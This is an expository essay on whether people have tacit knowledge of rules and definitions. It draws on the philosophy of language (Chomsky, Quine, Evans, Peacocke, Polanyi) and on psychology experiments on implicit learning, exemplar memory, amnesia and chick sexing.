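English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. "The dog that is barking is hungry" contains "is" twice. Speakers ask "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" and not "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" They move the "is" that belongs to the main clause rather than the first one, although many of them couldn't say what a main clause is.

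The linguist Noam Chomsky, who used examples of this kind, claimed in the 1960s that every speaker has internalised the grammar of their language. He thought speakers have tacit knowledge of its rules, meaning knowledge that shows in what they do but that they cannot put into words. A memorised list of sentences could not explain how people understand language, because a person has heard only a limited number of sentences but can understand any number of new ones. Something finite in that person must therefore be able to deal with all of them.

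Rules that correctly describe what a person does need not be rules the person knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares the speaker with a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe the cyclist's movements correctly, but nobody supposes that the cyclist knows them. Tacit knowledge of grammar would also be a strange sort of knowledge, because speakers aren't conscious of the rules, have the linguist's technical concepts only tacitly, if at all, and can't combine the rules with their other beliefs to reach new conclusions.

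### Two grammars and two schools

What would it mean to have one set of unstated rules in mind and not another? In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a streamlined modern one. The boys at one Danish school learn English by the old system and the boys at another learn it by the new one, but in the end they all sound alike.

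Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. But each system guides only half of them, since guiding is a matter of cause and effect. Quine adds that a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. Both systems also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them, apart from a few things they picked up at school.

Chomsky needs a middle position, in which rules guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine accepted that speakers must have some finite habit of building sentences, and thought this too obvious to argue about. But he objected to the claim that speakers unconsciously prefer one of two systems of rules that agree about every sentence. He also wondered whether two speakers who agree about every sentence must have the same unconscious rules.

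Definitions raise the same problem. A square is usually defined by its sides and angles, but it can also be defined as a four-sided figure whose diagonals are equal and cut each other in half at right angles. A child's perfect sorting of squares would fit both definitions, so more sorting would never show which of them is in the child's mind, if either.

Quine wanted the question settled by evidence from what speakers are disposed to do besides judging which sentences are well formed. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. The linguist could find out which transformations or inferences speakers accept. Asking them which division is the real one would be no help, because the linguist doesn't yet know what that question means.

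In "John saw Mary, and so did Peter", "saw Mary" seems to be a unit, but in "John saw, and Peter heard, the train", "John saw" seems to be one. This evidence can be messy, but it is the right sort, because the two grammars no longer predict exactly the same behaviour.

### Twenty words and a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to get such evidence, and Martin Davies developed it in 1987. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains Evans's example, a language with ten names and ten predicates. One name refers to John and another to Harry, while one predicate means "is bald" and another "is happy". Each sentence joins a name to a predicate, so the language has a hundred sentences.

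One theory of this language lists the meanings of its hundred sentences. A shorter, compositional theory has twenty-one axioms: ten for whom the names refer to, ten for what the predicates are true of, and one stating that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the person named. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a competent speaker's judgements fit both.

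The theories differ in how they divide up the speaker's ability. Evans suggested that a speaker tacitly knows the short theory if they have a separate state for each word, and if their understanding of any sentence depends on the states for its two words. The state for "John" would then help to explain how they understand ten sentences. Davies requires, more generally, that the structure of the theory mirror the causal structure of the ability. Where several meanings follow from one axiom in the theory, a single state in the speaker should help to cause all the corresponding judgements.

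This leads to different expectations about learning. Suppose a learner has heard all ten predicates applied to John and all ten people described as bald. That makes nineteen sentences, since "John is bald" is in both groups, and together they contain every word. If the learner then understands the other 81 sentences without help, the short theory explains why, whereas someone with a hundred separate pieces of knowledge would still have 81 to learn.

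People may also lose an ability through illness or forgetting. If a speaker has one state for "bald" and loses it, the speaker should lose all ten sentences about baldness together. If the speaker has a hundred separate states, there is no reason to lose only those ten. If the speaker lost ten sentences at random, the odds against all of them sharing a word would be more than 800 billion to one.

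One advantage of studying how people lose an ability, rather than how they learn it, is that the loss is evidence about how the ability works now. A learner might use a rule and later stop using it, as children stop using stabilisers once they can ride a bicycle.

This is a good reply to Quine, because it gives a clear sense to the claim that one of two equivalent theories is the right one for a particular speaker. Wright doubts that it shows the speaker has the axioms in mind. The pattern of loss shows that ten judgements have a common cause. We could record this by adding a note to the original list of meanings, saying which judgements depend on the same state in the nervous system. The evidence doesn't require that state to have the content "this name refers to John".

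Wright also points out that the short theory has twenty-one axioms but Evans mentions only twenty states. A person in all twenty states already understands every sentence, so there is nothing left for the last axiom to describe. One could move its content into the predicate axioms, so that each states how to combine its predicate with any name. To tell the two versions apart, we might look for a patient who still knows whom each name refers to and what each predicate is true of, but can no longer understand any sentence that joins them. Finding such a patient would suggest that there is a separate state for combining words.

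### Testing someone who sorts squares

We can apply the same test to people who sort things. Suppose two people separate squares from other shapes perfectly, one by checking sides and angles and the other by checking diagonals. Then both become unable to recognise right angles. The first now accepts any figure with four equal sides, including squashed diamonds. The second accepts any figure whose diagonals are equal and cut each other in half, which includes every rectangle. They sorted identically before the loss, but now each accepts shapes that the other correctly rejects.

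Good evidence could therefore favour one tacit definition over another without showing that the person uses a definition at all. Someone who compared the sides and angles of figures with those of remembered squares would also begin to accept squashed diamonds after losing the sense of right angles. The test shows which features matter to a person, but the person could use the same features to compare figures with a prototype or a set of exemplars.

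How someone responds to a correction should help show whether they sort by a tacit definition or by exemplars. Suppose a person's tacit definition of a chair requires a seat and a back, and a friend persuades them that a beanbag is a chair. To include the beanbag, they must drop the requirement of a back, and should then start to accept stools too. A person who sorts by exemplars will store the beanbag with the other chairs, accept similar squashy objects, and still exclude stools.

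The second response seems more natural, although a defender of tacit definitions can say that the person has added "or a beanbag" to the definition. If every correction adds another "or", the definition becomes a list of cases and no longer explains how the person classifies new ones.

Medin and Schaffer's nine cards provide a small test of this kind. People found one card easier to learn than another, even though the two were equivalent under the exact rule, and this counted against the most obvious tacit definition.

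Nobody has a convincing list of conditions that define tigers or furniture, which the method could then test. The method can compare candidate definitions but can't supply them, which is one reason for the interest in a different proposal, that people could find the definition by reflection.

### The rat and the poison

A state that passes Evans's test may not count as knowledge. Evans thought it would differ greatly from an ordinary belief. He gave the example of a rat that avoids a food because the food has made it sick. We might casually say the rat believes the food is poisonous, but all it does with this supposed belief is avoid the food.

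A person who believes that something is poisonous can use the belief in many ways, depending on what else they believe and want. They might keep the substance away from their children, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. By contrast, a speaker's state for "bald" seems to have only one use, helping them understand sentences about baldness. Wright asks what desire would lead the speaker to use it for anything else, and can't think of one.

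If someone had a tacit definition of "tiger" in this sense, it would be in their mind much as the aversion is in the rat's. It would cause them to call certain animals tigers, but they couldn't use it to write a field guide or settle an argument about ligers.

Wright suggests another way to think of hidden rules. Homing pigeons find their way back from places they have never visited. To explain this, a scientist might write a program that takes what a pigeon can sense as input and gives a direction of flight as output, then try to discover how the pigeon's nervous system carries it out. Nobody would conclude that pigeons know the program, and its steps need not correspond one to one with separate states of the bird. Wright admits it is unclear what it takes for a system to "embody" information. Still, on this approach a definition could guide a person's sorting even though the person doesn't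 know it in any ordinary sense.

### Peacocke's implicit conceptions

In a 1998 paper, Christopher Peacocke argued that people understand many concepts by having what he called implicit conceptions. Witmer (2009), in a review of Peacocke's *Truly Understood*, describes these as tacit knowledge, in the central cases knowledge of the rule that determines what a concept refers to. Peacocke thought implicit conceptions were needed to explain how people can rationally accept a new principle that they haven't derived from principles they already accepted.

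The word "or" is a simple case. Suppose someone who has never studied logic wonders whether "A or B" follows from A. They can imagine different situations and ask whether "A or B" would be true in each. It seems true if only A or only B is true, and false if neither is. Most people, perhaps after some hesitation, will call it true when both are. From these verdicts the person can work out that "A or B" is true if and only if at least one of the two is true. On Peacocke's view, this rule is the content of the implicit conception that produced the verdicts, and reflection has made it explicit.

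One of Peacocke's everyday examples is "chair". People who recognise chairs easily often struggle to define them. Someone might first define a chair as a seat with four legs, then think of an office chair on a single column and drop the requirement of four legs. They might try "a seat with a back", but that includes sofas, so they add that it is for one person. Each time, they correct the definition to fit their judgement of an example. According to Peacocke, the same implicit conception underlies all these judgements, and a thinker who reflects on enough cases may be able to state it.

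Reflection on cases is therefore supposed to work as the method of counterexamples always has, but with an explanation of why it should. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a related suggestion in 1969. Patients in psychoanalysis sometimes come to recognise a belief as their own "from the inside", and not just by observing their own behaviour. Nagel thought speakers often recognise an accurate rule of grammar in the same way, and that this is a reason to credit them with having known it already. In effect, he was saying that grammar can pass Wittgenstein's test of recognition in section 75.

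According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Stich doubts that speakers could have this experience of recognition with most of the rules linguists propose, because the rules are too abstract and technical. A definition of "chair" would avoid that problem, but recognition may be as unreliable a guide there as it was with "justified true belief".

The disagreement partly depends on whether hidden knowledge is open to reflection. In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman distinguishes implicit knowledge, which a speaker can reach by reasoning, from tacit knowledge, which they can't. She argues that speakers' knowledge of meaning is implicit. Peacocke's examples are also of implicit knowledge. The claim that this knowledge is accessible is bolder than Evans's, because it implies that reflection should succeed fairly often.

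### What Newton and Leibniz had in mind

Peacocke's most impressive example comes from the history of calculus. In the seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz could calculate how fast a quantity was changing, but neither could properly explain why the method worked. To find the rate at which x² grows as x grows, we increase x by a tiny amount h. The square grows by 2xh + h². Dividing by h gives 2x + h, and dropping the h because it is so small leaves 2x.

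The philosopher George Berkeley complained in 1734 that this made no sense. One can divide by h only if it isn't zero, but one can drop it only if it is. Mathematicians eventually answered him with an exact definition of a limit. ProofWiki's *Definition:Limit/Historical Note* credits Augustin-Louis Cauchy with the first rigorous definition, in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass later gave it roughly its modern form. Write r(h) for the ratio that one gets after dividing by h. Its limit as h approaches zero is L if:

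for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |r(h) − L| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ

We can bring the ratio as close to L as we like by making h small enough. In this example the ratio differs from 2x by exactly h, so we can let δ be ε to get within ε of 2x. Berkeley's objection no longer applies because h never has to be zero.

Peacocke suggests that Newton and Leibniz already had an implicit conception of a limit. This would explain why they used the method so well despite giving unsatisfactory accounts of it, and why it seems natural to say that later mathematicians explained the notion Newton and Leibniz had been using. If he is right, a tacit definition existed for more than a century before anyone stated it.

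But their calculations also fit other definitions. In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson made infinitely small quantities rigorous. He defined the rate of change as the ratio for an infinitely small h, rounded to the nearest ordinary number. This gives the same rates as the limit definition. Leibniz often wrote about infinitely small quantities, so one could argue that Robinson's definition is closer to what he had in mind. As with Quine's schoolboys, the same behavior fits both definitions, though nobody taught Leibniz either one.

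Some definitions that agree on Newton's examples disagree elsewhere. One could take a function's values at x + h and x − h and divide their difference by 2h. For x² this gives 2x again. But the two definitions disagree about a number's distance from zero, which falls steadily as the number rises to zero and then rises steadily. At zero, the usual definition gives no rate of change, because the ratio is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. The two-sided version gives 0. It is hard to see what in Newton's practice with smooth curves would have settled which answer was right.

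So Newton and Leibniz had much more than a lucky knack, but that doesn't mean they had the modern definition. Perhaps they had mastered a method and a range of examples that the later definition organised. In that case, Cauchy and Weierstrass's work was closer to explication, as Turing's work on computability arguably was, than to reading out a definition already in Newton's mind.

### Objections to implicit conceptions

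The philosopher Georges Rey replied to Peacocke in "What Implicit Conceptions Are Unlikely to Do". His later paper, *Concepts versus conceptions (again)* (Rey 2010), gives one reason to think that implicit conceptions can't determine what a concept is. It stresses that people who share a concept may have very different conceptions of the things it applies to. A carpenter and a toddler presumably have different ideas about chairs, and Newton and Weierstrass certainly had different ideas about limits. If they can still think about the same thing, something other than their individual conceptions must make this possible. An implicit conception might then explain very well how one person sorts chairs without being the definition of "chair".

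Josefa Toribio made a different objection in *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions* (1998). Peacocke thought that a person's pattern of inferences with a concept did not fully explain their understanding, and that the implicit conception explained the pattern. Toribio argued that the person's practical inferences are the implicit conception. Someone who moves from A to "A or B", and from "A or B" and "not A" to B, doesn't need a further representation of the rule for "or".

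Toribio's account assumes little, but it leaves very little of the hidden definition. To claim more, Peacocke needs evidence of a separate state that causes the inferences. Witmer notes that Peacocke later appealed to representations below the level of conscious thought, which psychologists would have to discover. In that case, reflecting on examples can suggest what the hidden rule is, but showing that one exists requires a test like Evans's.

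Trafford (2013), in *Inference and Rational Commitment*, objects that Peacocke just stipulates the content of the implicit conception of "or". Peacocke needs it to be the logician's rule so that people's inferences come out as correct, but that is no evidence that people have this rule in mind. Their reasoning can be surprisingly bad, even with "and". They often judge two things to be more probable together than one of them alone, which is impossible. Many accept that they were wrong when somebody explains the mistake. A believer in hidden rules will say that these people have recognised a rule they already had, while Trafford prefers to say that their understanding has improved.

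Implicit conceptions may not be exact definitions. On Peacocke's account, as Witmer reports it, a person who has the concept "oval" tacitly knows that to be oval is to be the same shape as "things of this sort", where "this sort" depends on the person's ability to recognise ovals by sight. This knowledge includes no list of conditions that could replace the ability. Someone who believes in implicit conceptions might therefore agree that people recognise ovals, and perhaps chairs, without having an exact definition in mind.

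Witmer also worries about circularity. If having a concept consists in tacitly knowing a rule that itself involves the concept, the rule can't explain how anyone acquires the concept. Peacocke accepts that his accounts are circular, but replies that they still contain claims people can check against their own understanding. That seems right, but it means an account is useful only to someone who can already apply the concept.

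### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, is usually cited for the idea that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" (*Tacit Knowing*, 1962). People can ride a bicycle well even if they can't explain how they keep their balance, or if their explanation is completely wrong.

We can also recognise a friend at a glance, even though any description we can give of the friend's face would fit millions of strangers. British police helped witnesses build a likeness of a suspect from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but even then the likeness was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

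Polanyi explained such abilities by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. When we recognise a friend, we attend to the person (focal awareness) while relying on the eyes, the mouth and the way the friend moves, without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). The features we rely on may be easy to notice or too slight to notice at all, as in some laboratory studies of learning that people cannot report.

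Much of this supports the idea of a tacit definition. Polanyi thought that cyclists know how to make the small movements that keep them upright but can't say what those movements are. He accepted that other people could discover some of them by filming the cyclist, and that this might help with training. If people can rely on a feature they can't name, their failure to state a definition doesn't prove that they lack one.

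But Polanyi did not think that this knowledge was a hidden text that could be read out. We know the parts of a face by what they contribute to the whole, and when we isolate one, it looks different and stops working as a clue. Attending to the parts can even ruin a performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Studying the parts separately may deepen our understanding, but only if we then put them back together, and a list of the parts doesn't tell us how to do that.

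A formula could still describe how the parts work together. An exemplar model, for instance, takes account of whole combinations of features, though no one could use it consciously to recognise a friend. So Polanyi's observations about attention describe what it is like to use a skill, but they don't rule out an exact process outside awareness.

Polanyi also argued, more generally, that definitions of words for things in the world must eventually rely on pointing to examples, and that the learner has to make an intelligent effort to see what they are examples of. So even a perfect definition in the mind would, like the classical theory's definitions, depend on some ability to recognise things without a definition.

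The philosopher Michael Dummett was cautious for a similar reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warned against explaining how people know their first language as if it were a second one. An English speaker can learn a French word by connecting it with an English one, but a child learning English has no earlier language in which to understand the definitions. Philosophers influenced by this argument often take concepts to be abilities rather than mental representations.

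Both arguments work well against a definition that its owner has to read and understand, but less well against one that operates like the program in Wright's pigeon. A thermostat can switch on the heating below eighteen degrees without understanding "eighteen" or "below", because its parts respond to temperature in the right way. The brain might apply a definition of "tiger" the same way, with no inner reader. Polanyi's examples can't rule this out, but they give no reason to believe it either, since the thermostat's makers know what rule they built into it and nobody knows of one for tigers.

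Polanyi also discusses taxonomists, who need years of practice before they can classify new insects reliably, however many descriptions they have read. Evidently the expert has learned something that the descriptions leave out. This could be a better definition, which the expert cannot state, or a memory of many individual insects.

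## Do people learn rules that they cannot report?

Nobody knows whether there is an exact rule for identifying insects or tigers that an expert could have learned. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a category with an exact rule, showing people some of its members and testing what they learn. The psychologist Arthur Reber did this in the 1960s. *Implicit learning*, a review of the research that followed, credits him with coining the term "implicit learning", which means learning something without being aware of what one is learning.

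### A grammar for strings of letters

Reber's rules were artificial grammars, which produce strings of letters. Here is a small invented example. You make a string by beginning at Start, choosing any line for your current position, writing its letter and moving to the next position.

| Position | Letter | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | T | 1 |
| Start | V | 2 |
| 1 | P | 1 |
| 1 | T | 3 |
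| 2 | X | 2 |
| 2 | V | 3 |
| 3 | P | 2 |
| 3 | S | End |

This grammar produces TTS, TPPTS, VXVS, TTPVS and any number of longer strings. It doesn't produce TPVS, because T leads to position 1, P leads back to position 1, and V isn't allowed there. Anyone with the table can work out whether the grammar produces a given string.

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, describe Reber's 1967 experiment. People memorised strings from a grammar, then judged whether new strings fitted its rules. They classified 79 per cent of 44 strings correctly, well above chance, but couldn't say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out rules of the grammar, much as children are supposed to do with their first language.

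If Reber was right, these people had something very like a tacit definition. But they either didn't have the whole grammar or didn't apply it properly, because it would have given them the right answer every time.

### Pairs of letters

The participants may have learned something much simpler. In the grammar above, X never follows T, so someone who remembers which pairs of letters they have seen can reject TXVS without knowing the grammar. The same person would have trouble rejecting TPVS, because TP, PV and VS all occur in correct strings.

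In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested people with both kinds of incorrect string. On a scale where 0 means guessing, participants scored 22 at detecting strings that contained an illegal pair, but only 7 when the pairs were legal but in the wrong order. They were also good at recognising the pairs when they saw them separately. A simulation that used only how often each pair had occurred did about as well as the participants, except that the participants also knew which pairs could begin or end a string.

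Other experimenters found that people learn somewhat longer pieces of strings too. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, gave participants the beginning of a string and asked which letters could come next. Participants noticed some legal pairs in illegal places, so they knew more than a list of pairs. But their knowledge of parts of strings was enough to explain how they classified whole strings.

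The best evidence that people learn something more abstract comes from experiments that replace the letters. Gerry Altmann and colleagues had people study letter strings, then judge sequences of musical tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. Studying the strings improved their judgements by about 5 percentage points. Remembering that P follows T can't help directly with tones, so these people must have learned something that didn't depend on the letters.

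People could still have learned much less than the grammar. Someone who noticed that many strings begin with a repeated letter, as TTS does, might favour tone sequences that begin with a repeated note. Shanks and St. John suggest that people may learn a few regularities like this and might report them if asked. They also point out that people do worse when the letters change, which wouldn't happen if people relied only on abstract rules.

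### How to find out what someone is aware of

Asking people for the rules is a poor test of awareness if they have learned something other than the rules. Under Shanks and St. John's information criterion, the experimenter must ask about the information that affects what people do.

They illustrate it with an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues. A target appeared in one of four quarters of a screen, in sequences of seven trials. Its positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials together determined its position on the seventh. Over thousands of sequences people became faster at finding the target, but nobody could describe the rule. However, given only the target's position on the sixth trial, some quarters were twice as likely as others on the seventh. People could have used this partial regularity to respond faster, and under Lewicki's test they would have counted as unaware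 even if they had described this regularity perfectly.

Shanks and St. John's second requirement, the sensitivity criterion, is that the test of awareness must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. People recognise many things they can't recall without a prompt, so an open question about the rules may miss much of what they know. When Reber and Rhianon Allen asked participants to justify their judgements, the participants gave reasons for 821 of 2,000, most commonly that a pair of letters was or wasn't allowed.

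A defender of unconscious learning can object that recognition tests overestimate conscious knowledge, since someone may choose the right pair just because it feels familiar. Shanks and St. John think this is unlikely when people have plenty of time to reflect, but they admit that their assumption may be wrong. Perruchet and Pacteau raise a different doubt about Reber's view. In experiments where a tone predicts an electric shock, people seem to learn the connection only if they become aware of it. It would be odd if they needed awareness to learn something so simple but not to learn the rules of a grammar.

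Whether people are conscious of the letter pairs matters a great deal for theories of consciousness but less for tacit definitions, because knowing a list of familiar pairs isn't knowing the grammar, even if that knowledge is wholly unconscious.

### Sorting without remembering

Patients with amnesia provide another kind of evidence. Damage to the medial (inner) temporal lobes can leave people unable to remember recent events but still able to learn in other ways. Paul Reber (2013), a different researcher from Arthur Reber, traces this discovery to Suzanne Corkin's 1968 work with the patient H.M.

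In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed amnesic patients distorted copies of a dot pattern, like those in Posner and Keele's experiments. The patients then classified new patterns about as well as healthy people did, but were worse at recognising patterns they had seen. Knowlton and Squire inferred that people learn categories and remember individual cases with different memory systems. This seems to refute exemplar models, since people who can't remember earlier cases should have nothing to compare new ones with.

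Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, replied that one store of exemplars could produce both results if patients' memories were less distinct. The exemplar formula represents this as a lower sensitivity, c. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has seen ten patterns, each at a distance of 1 from the others. A new member of the category is also at a distance of 1 from all ten, and an outsider is at a distance of 3. Their summed similarities are:

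| Test pattern | High sensitivity (c = 2) | Low sensitivity (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before | 2.22 | 6.46 |
| New member | 1.35 | 6.07 |
| Outsider | 0.02 | 2.23 |

With high sensitivity, a pattern the person has seen scores 64 per cent more than a new member of the category. With low sensitivity, the difference is under 7 per cent, so it is hard to tell which patterns the person has seen. But a new member still scores nearly three times as much as a pattern outside the category, which may be enough to classify it correctly.

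Nosofsky and Zaki tested healthy people after different delays, assuming that forgetting also lowers sensitivity. The results closely matched the difference between Knowlton and Squire's patients and controls. So the original findings don't require two memory systems, but they don't rule them out.

*Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, by Palmeri and Flanery, describes an experiment that induced what they called profound amnesia in healthy students. They told the students that patterns had flashed by too quickly to notice during an earlier task, when no patterns had been shown. The students still classified the test patterns better than chance, because many of the patterns resembled one another and the students could learn the category during the test. Some of the amnesic patients' success could have the same explanation.

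Knowlton and Squire (1996) also tested amnesic patients on artificial grammars. The patients classified strings about as well as controls did, even when the letters changed, and like controls they were influenced by how often they had seen parts of a string. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn both abstract and item-specific information without consciously remembering the strings. Anyone who believes in unconscious rules needs evidence of abstract learning, but simple patterns of repetition might again be enough to explain that part of the result.

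### One learning system or two?

Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed that people have two systems for learning categories. With the verbal, or declarative, system, people try out rules that they can put into words. The procedural system gradually connects what they see with a response, as when they learn a physical skill. Ashby and Valentin describe the two kinds of task that researchers use to separate the systems.

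Suppose people have to sort striped discs whose stripes vary in thickness and tilt. In a rule-based task, category A might contain all the discs with thick stripes. In an information-integration task, a disc might belong to A if the thickness of its stripes, on one scale, exceeds their tilt on another. The second rule is just as exact, but "thicker than it is tilted" makes little sense in ordinary language because thickness and angle have no common unit. People can still learn to sort the discs fairly well.

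The procedural system is thought to need prompt feedback because it learns by strengthening the connection a person has just used. PsyPost's *Strongest evidence yet of two distinct human cognitive systems* reports a test of this by J. David Smith and colleagues. They withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials, then gave it with the correct responses grouped together and the errors grouped together. People still learned the rule-based categories, presumably because they could keep a rule in mind and check how well it had worked, but they no longer learned the information-integration categories.

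Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish had already criticised this line of argument in 2011. They pointed out that a change can affect two tasks differently even if both depend on the same system. Tiredness, for example, may ruin somebody's chess without affecting their noughts and crosses, but that doesn't show that the two games use separate systems. They recommended plotting accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other under many conditions. If a single underlying quantity determines both, the points should lie on one rising curve, which may be steep in places and flat in others. They found that much of the evidence for two systems was compatible with a single curve, and that some of it depended on including people who had learned almost nothing.

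Smith's result is harder to dismiss, because late feedback eliminated one kind of learning. But his rule-based task used one feature and his other task used two. In 2019 Mike Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky reported that late feedback also impaired learning of a two-feature rule that can be stated in words. This suggests that people failed to learn Smith's other task at least partly because it was more complex.

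The two sides still disagree, partly because it isn't clear what would count as a separate system. *Single versus Multiple Systems of Learning and Memory* argues that no single criterion can decide when two parts of a model are two systems. Some recent experiments instead look for differences between people doing the same task. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes one in which people learned to classify twelve invented words as plants or animals. Words ending in "t" were plants, and words ending in "k", such as "lonsink", were animals. People could learn all twelve by finding the rule or by memorising the words.

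The experimenters then asked about new words such as "lonsint", which is a plant according to the rule but looks like a familiar animal name. Rule learners tend to call it a plant, and exemplar learners tend to call it an animal. Both kinds of learner could have had perfect scores before the new words appeared. People's preference for rules or exemplars was fairly stable across tasks and didn't depend on their working memory.

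*Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning* offers more support for unconscious abstraction. In its first experiment, 226 people saw scenes in which certain shapes always appeared in pairs. Each person saw only horizontal or only vertical pairs in the first phase, then new pairs of both orientations in the second. The 34 people who could report the pairs learned new ones with the familiar orientation well, scoring 67.6 per cent. The other 192 did better with the unfamiliar orientation, scoring above chance on those pairs. But in a later experiment, people who slept between the phases did better with the familiar orientation even if they couldn't report what they had learned. They seem to have learned something abstract without being able to say it, though "the pairs are vertical" is a much simpler generalisation than a grammar.

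### Sexing day-old chicks

Philosophers and psychologists who discuss knowledge that people can't explain often mention chick sexers. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, since males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. Professional sexers sort about a thousand chicks an hour. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

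In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what the experts looked for to tell male chicks from females. They began with Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years. A sexer opens the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Biederman and Shiffrar gave Carlson photographs of this area and asked him to circle the important part. When they compared the beads he circled, they noticed that the males' were convex and the females' were flat or concave. They showed the difference in a drawing, and Carlson agreed that it was a reliable sign.

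They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet, with two pictures of each sex. The instructions were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look for the bead between or just above the lobes' ends. A male's bead would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

Students and academics with no experience of chicks classified 18 photographs of chicks by sex. Half the photographs showed males. One group was right 60.5 per cent of the time. They then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, classified the photographs again in a different order, and were right 84 per cent of the time. Another group, who repeated the test without instructions, went from 59 per cent to 54 per cent. Five professional chick sexers, with an average of 24 years' experience, scored 72 per cent on the same photographs.

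These results don't show that a minute's reading is better than 24 years' practice, because the photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types. The professionals never misclassified the most common types. Weighting the results by how often each type occurs raised their score to 84 per cent, compared with 90 for the instructed novices. In some photographs, the angle or shading made the bead look the wrong shape. With a live chick, a sexer can also squeeze the bead gently and watch it change. The professionals said their best accuracy at work was over 99 per cent.

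Which photographs people misjudged is more informative than how many they misjudged. Before the novices read the sheet, they and the professionals found different photographs difficult, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the photographs was only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82. This suggests that the professionals were also relying on the shape of the bead, though any method that used the bead would have done worse on photographs that didn't show it clearly.

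The experts had some of the rule in mind and could report some of it. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and they said they looked at the bead. But none remembered seeing a diagram like the one on the sheet. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their answers, and they talked about matching each chick to one of many "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand.

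The professionals thought it took them only two or three months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and then several years to learn the rare types. One hatchery gave them a good incentive to learn these too, paying one cent for every correct chick and charging 35 cents for every mistake. A sexer would earn 28 cents per hundred chicks at 98 per cent accuracy, and about 78 cents at 99.4 per cent.

Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that experts use the shape of the bead for most chicks and remember particular types when the shape isn't clear. This seems the most plausible account. The instruction sheet therefore captures a large part of the skill, but it isn't a complete definition that the experts had and couldn't express. The reader still has to judge what looks round, and a sexer who followed the sheet exactly would probably lose money.

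Horsey argues that recognition at a glance depends on separate cues, even when people can't name them. Bird-watchers, for example, often identify a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz". A crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail. The tail had evidently contributed to the general impression, although the watchers hadn't been aware of checking for one.

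Experiments on reading provide more systematic evidence. When experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, people often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing, although most people think they recognise whole words at a glance. This supports Horsey's claim that people can use cues they are not aware of. But, as with the Evans and Davies test, knowing which cues a person depends on doesn't show that the person has a rule about them.

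### When people have a perfect rule

Scott Allen and Lee Brooks studied the opposite situation in 1991 by telling people the rule at the start. People had to classify drawings of imaginary animals as builders or diggers. An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it was a digger. People practised on eight animals, five times each, and then classified new ones.

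Each new animal closely resembled one of the practice animals, but sometimes belonged to the other category. For example, an animal with long legs, a rounded body and spots is a builder, but the same animal without spots is a digger. People were slower and much less accurate with these misleading lookalikes than with new animals that resembled a practice animal from the same category. They knew a rule that settled every case by counting features, but their memories of earlier animals still affected their answers.

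Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule*, questioned how general this effect was. It disappeared when they removed two possible flaws in the original design, but returned when the new animals looked more like the old ones. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, raised a problem with the rule. Like Hampton's formula for sports, "at least two of three" amounts to a prototype with a threshold, so it could encourage people to judge by similarity.

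In *Exemplar Similarity and Rule Application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2010) used rules that require every listed feature. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes one of these rules, under which a figure counted as an A when it had a central cross, a curly line above it and a downward-pointing triangle at the sides. People saw twelve examples that followed the rule, then classified new figures, some of which resembled the examples in ways irrelevant to the rule.

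People made few mistakes, but they were quicker to accept figures that resembled the examples. Attending to this resemblance could only hurt their performance, so Hahn and colleagues concluded that participants couldn't help doing it. These people had a classical definition in mind and mostly applied it, but similarity also affected their responses. An effect of similarity on someone's judgements therefore doesn't prove that the person has no definition.

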